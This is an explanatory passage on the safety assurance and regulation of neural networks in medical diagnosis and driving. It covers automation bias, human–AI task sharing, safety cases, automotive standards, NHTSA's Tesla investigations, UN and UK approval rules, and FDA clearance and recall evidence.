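Even the most experienced group of radiologists misclassified more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. As monitors, they did about as well as the monitor in fog. Choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer, and radiologists reading alone would have made some of these mistakes too. But the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which should have made the readers more suspicious than real software would.

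Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where clinicians received advice from a language model, a neural network that writes text. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) ended up in the clinicians' final notes. They also found that an existing risk to the patient was fully removed in 118 encounters. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. The clinicians often failed to catch harmful advice, but patients as a group don't seem to have been worse off.

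More alerts don't necessarily help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin review evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the notifications repeat, and describe one strategy that deliberately withholds some AI recommendations to reduce automation bias. They also cite an argument that oversight requires not just a clinician's presence but also knowledge, time to think, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene.

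### Better together

People and networks can still do better together than either does alone, if they make different mistakes. Suppose a network classifies 500 of 1,000 images with high confidence, meaning that its output is close to 0 or 1. It is wrong on 1% of those and on 15% of the rest. A doctor is wrong on 4% of the first group and 6% of the second. The network alone makes 80 errors and the doctor alone makes 50. If the network classifies the first group and the doctor the second, they make 5 + 30 = 35 errors.

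In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig and colleagues used stored mammograms from German screening to simulate dividing cases between a network and a radiologist. The network alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided only the cases it was confident about, 63% of the external test set, and left the others to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The simulation reused the radiologists' old decisions, so it couldn't show how they would read if they no longer saw any of the easy cases. The MASAI trial, in which radiologists read with AI and found more cancers, is better evidence that such an arrangement can work in practice, although it had no group that relied on AI alone.

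*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. A doctor with the final say may therefore improve the diagnoses of a mediocre network but worsen those of a very good one, at least when the doctor reviews every case instead of a well-chosen share.

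Doctors who share the work with AI may also lose some of the skill that makes them useful as a fallback. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. If the drop does come from lost practice, hospitals will notice it mainly when the software is down or gives no answer.

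## Safety cases and the decision to allow use

Someone has to decide whether a network may go into service, based on test results, proofs and monitors that each cover only part of the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break one claim about the whole system into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They also explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the main one. A good safety case also states the remaining doubts.

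### Two sketches

Suppose a company wants to sell a system in which an end-to-end network steers, ordinary radar cruise control sets the speed, and a driver supervises. The main claim of its safety case is that, on dry motorways in daylight, cars with this system injure people no more often than cars driven by careful people on the same roads.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
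| The network steers only in the stated conditions | Map limits, tests of a monitor for fog and glare | The same fog may blind the network and the monitor |
| Staying in the lane at a safe distance prevents injuries | Engineers' analysis of hazards | Nobody can list every hazard on an open road |
| The network keeps the car in its lane | Simulated drives, test miles, proofs about fog | Real pictures differ from simulated and blended ones |
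| The driver corrects the network's errors in time | Trials with volunteers, a camera that watches the driver | Attention may fade over months of use |
| Cars on sale run the version that engineers tested | Automatic comparison of the weights | Rounding differs slightly between computers |

The evidence is strongest for the last claim, since a program can compare the weights exactly. It is probably weakest for the claims about hazards and drivers. If the engineers forget that a cyclist may be in the lane, a thousand perfect drives between the lane markings won't reveal the omission. A trial lasting a few weeks can't show how closely people watch the road after a year without a serious error.

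For a network that screens for retinopathy in primary care, the main claim might be that using it leads to no more loss of sight than existing screening does. The numbers here come from the IDx-DR trial and the earlier example of a rare form of disease.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and cameras resemble those in the trial | Intended-use statement, image-quality check | Clinics may buy a new camera |
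| The reference standard finds the eyes that need treatment | Expert graders with more detailed images | Experts disagree about borderline eyes |
| Sensitivity is at least 80% | 198 diseased patients, 95% interval 81.8% to 91.2% | The average can hide a rare form of disease |
| No form of the disease fares much worse | 20 patients with the rare form, none missed | The miss rate could still be 14% |
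| Patients whom the network flags get treatment in time | Referral records | Some patients can't make the journey |

The interval for sensitivity extends below the trial's goal of 85%, so "at least 85%" would claim more than the trial showed. The evidence is weakest on rare forms of disease and on what happens to patients after the diagnosis. An accuracy trial ends when the network gives its answer, so it provides no evidence about treatment.

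Doubts about separate claims add up. Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of the five claims in the second table, and the argument needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. However the doubts are related, it can't be lower than 75%, because five doubts of 5% add up to at most 25%. But if the company is only 70% sure that patients get treatment in time, the probability can't exceed 70%, even if the other four claims are certain. More accuracy testing would then do little for the safety case. (The system might still be safe if a claim fails, but the case would no longer show it.)

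### Standards for cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics and software in cars, was written for conventional code. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which requires the most rigorous development. A sudden swerve on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 if drivers can't easily correct it, but 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 if the manufacturer assumes that almost all of them can. A manufacturer that is optimistic about human supervision can therefore do less work to meet the standard.

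*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, which confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. For example, the standard requires engineers to inspect code and measure how much of it their tests run. PilotNet's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a reviewer can find no flaws in it without learning anything about how the car drives. Testing it on a single image also runs practically every line. Borg and colleagues recommended putting a simpler safety mechanism around the network and testing the whole system in simulation.

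ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Engineers applying it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios.

Unknown causes of error are harder to deal with, but engineers can use statistics to estimate how often they will lead to errors. If engineers sort 500 recorded driving errors by cause, and 40 of the errors have a cause that appears only once, the Good–Turing method estimates that about 40/500, or 8%, of future errors will have a cause not yet seen. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the recorded driving, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new causes will be.

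Neither standard gives much guidance on training data. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends both to AI in vehicles and covers how developers specify, collect and check data. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed guidance for building the safety case of a learned component. It provides a template argument for each of six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the data stage, developers argue that their examples are relevant, complete, balanced and accurately labelled.

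AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. This suits a network that detects pedestrians for a separate braking system, because engineers can work out how early it must detect them. AMLAS is less helpful for an end-to-end steering network, because the requirement for that network is close to "drive safely".

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics that the safety case must either cover or give a reason for leaving out, which makes it harder to overlook road users such as cyclists. It also requires companies to track measurements that would show a claim failing in use. In the steering example, these could include how often drivers fail to correct an error. But UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for how well a vehicle drives.

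### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the danger. The people responsible for it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

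A convincing safety case is useful evidence only if unsafe systems are unlikely to get one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, and every safe system gets a convincing safety case. If 80% of unsafe systems also get one, seeing the safety case raises the probability that the system is safe only to 56% (0.5 / 0.9). If good reviewers reduce that 80% to 20%, the probability rises to 83% (0.5 / 0.6).

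Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can build Leveson's search for danger into them. Engineers can state each doubt, such as "the monitor may miss glare", and keep the claim open until someone has tested it. Defenders also point out that any approval process can suffer from confirmation bias, and that a written argument at least lets outsiders find gaps in it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases".

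This reply seems right, but it relies on reviewers who have time, access and a reason to find faults. Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they need approval before they can earn anything from the system. If they can also keep the case secret, outsiders can't correct their bias.

### Self-certification in the United States

No federal rule requires an American carmaker to submit a safety case. As Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains, NHTSA sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and the agency investigates when a certified car appears to violate them. Regulators therefore examine much of the evidence about driving software only after the cars are on the road.

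In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA had 58 reports, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the reports, the car went through a red light and then crashed in the intersection, according to Carrier Management (2025). A driver in Houston had told the agency in 2024 that FSD wasn't recognising traffic signals.

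In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions about FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) states that the investigation will assess whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond appropriately. Under a safety-case regime, Tesla would have had to provide evidence on this before selling the system. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the agency was looking into 62 complaints by December and later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to reply. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) mentioned the investigation again in October 2026 but reported no outcome.

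A preliminary evaluation is the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall. A separate evaluation, on visibility, has already advanced to an engineering analysis. These investigations depend partly on Tesla's own records. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the worst crashes may be missing from those records.

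Self-certification checks a car against the standards that apply to it. Tesla certified that its robotaxi, the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards. It put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine whether Tesla had treated some standards as not applying to the car.

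Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA then sent 21 requests for information, with answers due under oath by 30 September. One concerns a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. In another, NHTSA asks whether Tesla temporarily attached manual controls to certify the car. Others cover mirrors, displays and turn signals. NHTSA has proposed updating the brake standard for automated vehicles, but the existing standard applies until the agency finishes the update.

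None of these requests concerns how well the software drives, so a Cybercab with excellent software could fail for lack of a brake pedal, while a car that has one could pass with much worse software.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which allows a company to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026). Its competitor Zoox applied for one, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. This argument is closer to the main claim of a safety case than a promise about pedals.

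*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had answered NHTSA's questions, but that the public version of its answers contains no information. NHTSA can still judge the full answers, but the public can't inspect them, and by the definition used so far, assurance has to be open to inspection by others.

### Approval under UN and British rules

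In many other countries, an authority must grant "type approval" to a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, whose signatory countries recognise one another's type approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, lets each country choose between type approval and self-certification, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

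The manufacturer has to document a safety case and test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that its virtual tests are credible, have its safety management audited, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent human.

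According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for a technology with no complete specification, since a company could train its software to pass any fixed set of tests. But approval then depends heavily on how well the authority's reviewers can find flaws in a persuasive safety case. If a lenient authority approves a system, other countries may have to accept the approval.

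The UK plans to require a further decision after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must judge that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads before authorising it to do so, and must then monitor its performance in use, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Authorisation also shifts legal responsibilities to the company, according to UK Parliament records.

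Little of this was fully in force by late 2026. The UK government expected the UN regulation to take effect in early 2027, although UN News had reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month. A consultation on the British safety principles closed on 9 September, and the Act isn't due to be fully implemented until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government had brought forward small pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026.

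The Act sets the standard at that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than the average. Because the crash rate of such drivers is unknown, the government proposes to judge vehicles on their behaviour instead: vehicle control, response to hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptation to road conditions. It reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

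An examiner can learn a lot from watching a person drive for 40 minutes, because people who handle one bend well rarely swerve when the next is slightly darker. One of the steering networks in the *DeepXplore* experiments did swerve in that situation. A network could therefore drive carefully throughout a test and still have faults that no careful human driver has, so a safety case would need separate evidence that a network that does well in the test will also drive safely elsewhere.

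### How the FDA clears a diagnostic network

Medical regulators do require evidence before sale, but often less than a patient might expect. Nearly all AI devices in the US go through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. This route doesn't require prospective testing on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). IDx-DR had no predicate, so the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, with the trial of 900 people as evidence. Later retinal devices can use IDx-DR as their predicate.

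Comparing each device with an earlier one saves time, but small losses can add up. Suppose reviewers accept a device whose sensitivity is up to 2 percentage points lower than the earlier device's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80%. The FDA doesn't apply a fixed margin like this, and reviewers can ask for more evidence, so the example shows a possible risk rather than a measured decline.

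Updates raise the same problem within a single product. The FDA can permit some updates in advance by authorising a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, it might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network for a new retinal camera if the retrained network detects disease in at least 87% of 500 new diseased eyes.

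The test in the plan has to be hard to pass by luck. If an unsuitable version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An update like Transpara 2.1 could also pass a test of average performance, even though 11 screening-detected cancers lost their top score. Approving it might be the right decision, but the plan has to require someone to count such losses before they can be weighed.

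The FDA is still working out how to apply these ideas to newer systems. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. National Law Review (2026) describes a proposal to base the level of scrutiny on how much the output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. A "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train, would combine standard benchmarks with clinical confirmation. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, which another company may control and change.

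The comparison with doctors has the same weakness as the British comparison with careful drivers. A few hundred questions are enough to examine a medical student because a student who recognises pneumonia at one hospital will usually recognise it at the next. Zech's networks didn't do this reliably, so the clinical confirmation matters more than the benchmarks and has to include hospitals unfamiliar to the network.

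The paper is not even draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year and to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, a draft since January 2025.

In the EU, most diagnostic software already needs an independent review under medical device law. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including rules on data quality and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the start dates for these duties have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

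### Do clinical studies prevent recalls?

If clinical studies catch faults before sale, devices with such studies should need fewer recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined this in June 2026 in a cohort study of 903 FDA-authorised devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%) by the end of August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
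|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. The researchers then adjusted for other features of the devices. The hazard ratios below compare recall rates for devices with and without a given feature, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
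|---|---|---|
| Combines software with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Safety notice in the European database only | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Reports in both the US and European databases | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Not eligible for outside review | 1.67 | 0.86–5.05 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84–5.20 |
| Information on a clinical study missing | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

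Most of the intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers still list missing study information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

For devices that definitely had no study, the adjusted difference also looks small. A typical device with no reported problems has an estimated 4.91% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.69% if it had one. The ratio is about 1.3, compared with 3 before adjustment, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely. Some of the drop in the ratio may come from the statistical method, which shrinks weakly supported effects towards zero.

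Hardware could explain much of the unadjusted difference in recall rates between devices with and without a clinical study. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. A device with a battery or a pump has more parts that can fail. If clinical studies had no effect on recalls, but 60% of devices without a study and 10% of those with one contained hardware, the expected recall rates would be 0.6 × 12.1 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 8.1% without a study and 0.1 × 12.1 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 3.1% with one, close to the real rates.

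Even a clear association wouldn't show that studies prevent recalls, because careful companies may both run studies and build better devices. Recalls also depend on how hard people look for faults.

Lee and colleagues found a stronger association. In their sample of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, and the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for hardware, which may be why their estimate is higher.

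They also found that 43% of the 182 recalls in their sample came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. They suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. For the retinal network described above, that data could include whether the patients it flagged got treatment.
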